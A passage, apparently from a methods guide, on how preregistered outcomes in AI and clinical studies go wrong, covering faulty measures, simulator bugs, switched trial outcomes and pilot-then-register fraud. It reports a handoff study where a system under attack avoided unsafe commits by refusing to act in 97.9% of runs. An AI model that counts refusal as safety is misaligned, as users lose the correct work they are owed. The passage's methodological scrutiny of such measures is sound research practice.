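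Tu set some of the rules for choosing a statistical test after the raw success counts were visible in the logs. On one comparison, the two candidate tests gave p = 0.046 and p = 0.054, so the choice of test would have determined whether the result was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Tu used a threshold of 0.02, and neither result was significant at that level.

In the running example, the experimenters could safely replace the honesty questions if a pilot showed every agent scoring 98, but not after comparing the work and neutral arms, even if the new questions were better. After that comparison, they should report the registered result first, followed by the result from the new questions, labelled as exploratory.

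### When a registered outcome measures the wrong thing

Registering an outcome fixes how it will be measured, even if the measure is faulty. In the routing study, language models classified requests as medical or not. Chen had required at least 85% of the requests they labelled medical to actually be medical. Checks of two sets of labels gave 70% and 75%, so Chen downgraded all the medical results to exploratory. An AI assistant had supplied the reference labels for the 70% figure, so that check is weaker evidence. The rule was still a good one because it set a standard for the measure and a consequence for missing it. A drift experiment could similarly require its judge model's ratings to agree with human readers' ratings on a sample of honesty transcripts.

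Software can also change what a measure counts. Tu's simulator reset itself after 24 seconds without signalling this to the program that ran the experiment, so some recorded successes came after the robot arm had moved to a new starting position. Excluding those successes changes the counts in the main comparison from 26 and 25 to 19 and 21, which reverses the small difference but leaves the conclusion the same. Tu kept the registered counts as primary and reported the others next to them.

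A measure can work as written and still leave out something important. A count of unsafe commits, for example, doesn't show whether a system avoided them by refusing to act. When attackers altered the signed lists, the system in the handoff study made no unsafe commits, but it refused to act in 97.9% of runs. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and registered a second outcome, the share of runs in which the system carried out a fully correct decision. Signing made the system safer but did not improve its decisions, since without an attack that share was 43.8% for both signed lists and ordinary messages.

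The OpenAI study has a less obvious mismatch. Its researchers say they care most about forecasts that are wrong by a large factor, but factors are awkward to test statistically, so they registered a score based on probability. For a behaviour with true rate θ and forecast p, both small, the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately

θ ln(θ/p) − θ + p.

The forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 63.4, an error by a factor of 1.7. For extremism the figures were 1.3 and 4.6, a factor of 3.5. The formula gives harassment a penalty of about 8.1 per 100,000 and extremism about 2.5. The penalty for harassment is more than three times as large, despite the smaller error by factor, because harassment is more common. A forecast could therefore score well and still be badly wrong about rare behaviour, which may be the most serious.

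A measure may also fail to test what it is named for. In Gringras's study of scaffolds, some registered items meant to test sycophancy did not test it. Researchers can catch this with little effort by reading a few dozen questions and answers before registering.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how often researchers depart from their registered outcomes, because outsiders have checked. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and 2016, and compared the reported outcomes with the planned ones. Only 9 of the 67 trials had no discrepancies that needed correcting. In total, researchers had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. The project sent a correction letter for each of the other 58 trials, and the journals published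 23 of the letters.

Changes to a registered primary outcome tend to help the researchers, though not every change is an attempt to mislead. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) found that 46 of 147 properly registered trials reported a different primary outcome from the registered one. They could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

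The AI papers disclose their changes far more openly than the trials in COMPare did, but this comparison makes AI research look better than it is. Medical journals require registration, while these AI researchers chose it, so they are probably more careful than most. They also reported their own changes. An equivalent of COMPare would need access to dated plans. That is easy for OpenAI's study, which was registered on the public Open Science Framework, but harder for Chen's routing study, whose author stored the plans in a private repository before releasing them.

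### Whether registration binds when pilots are cheap

A team could run an experiment as cheap as the one on value dynamics 14 times for under $2,000. If there were no real effect, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be 51%, and the team could register the experiment after seeing that result and then publish it. Nobody could do the same with a drug trial, which would mean secretly treating 500 patients before registering.

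That is fraud, and it is probably much rarer than honest tinkering. If a team registers the most promising prompt from its pilots and collects fresh data, the new test still has a 5% false-positive rate for that prompt, no matter how many prompts the team tried. But the result may not hold for the other prompts, which is one reason to disclose pilots, as Vaccaro's template requires.

Fresh data are also harder to get from a model than from people. Chen and colleagues set their models to temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so repeating a request should usually give the same answer. A pilot on the main tasks would have revealed most of the final result, so they piloted on a separate set of six tasks. Drift researchers should likewise keep pilot tasks out of the main pool.

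Registration constrains researchers most when the data can't exist yet. OpenAI's March forecasts concerned conversations that users would have between 7 and 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, so nobody could have computed the outcomes beforehand. The routing study lacked this protection because anyone could have analysed its public datasets at any time.

Drift experimenters can create similar conditions by registering before the model they plan to test comes out, or by asking another team to run the 80 histories. They could also publish their code and name a future public lottery draw whose numbers will select the tasks. Any of these would make a secret rehearsal less useful, because nobody could know exactly which experiment to rehearse.
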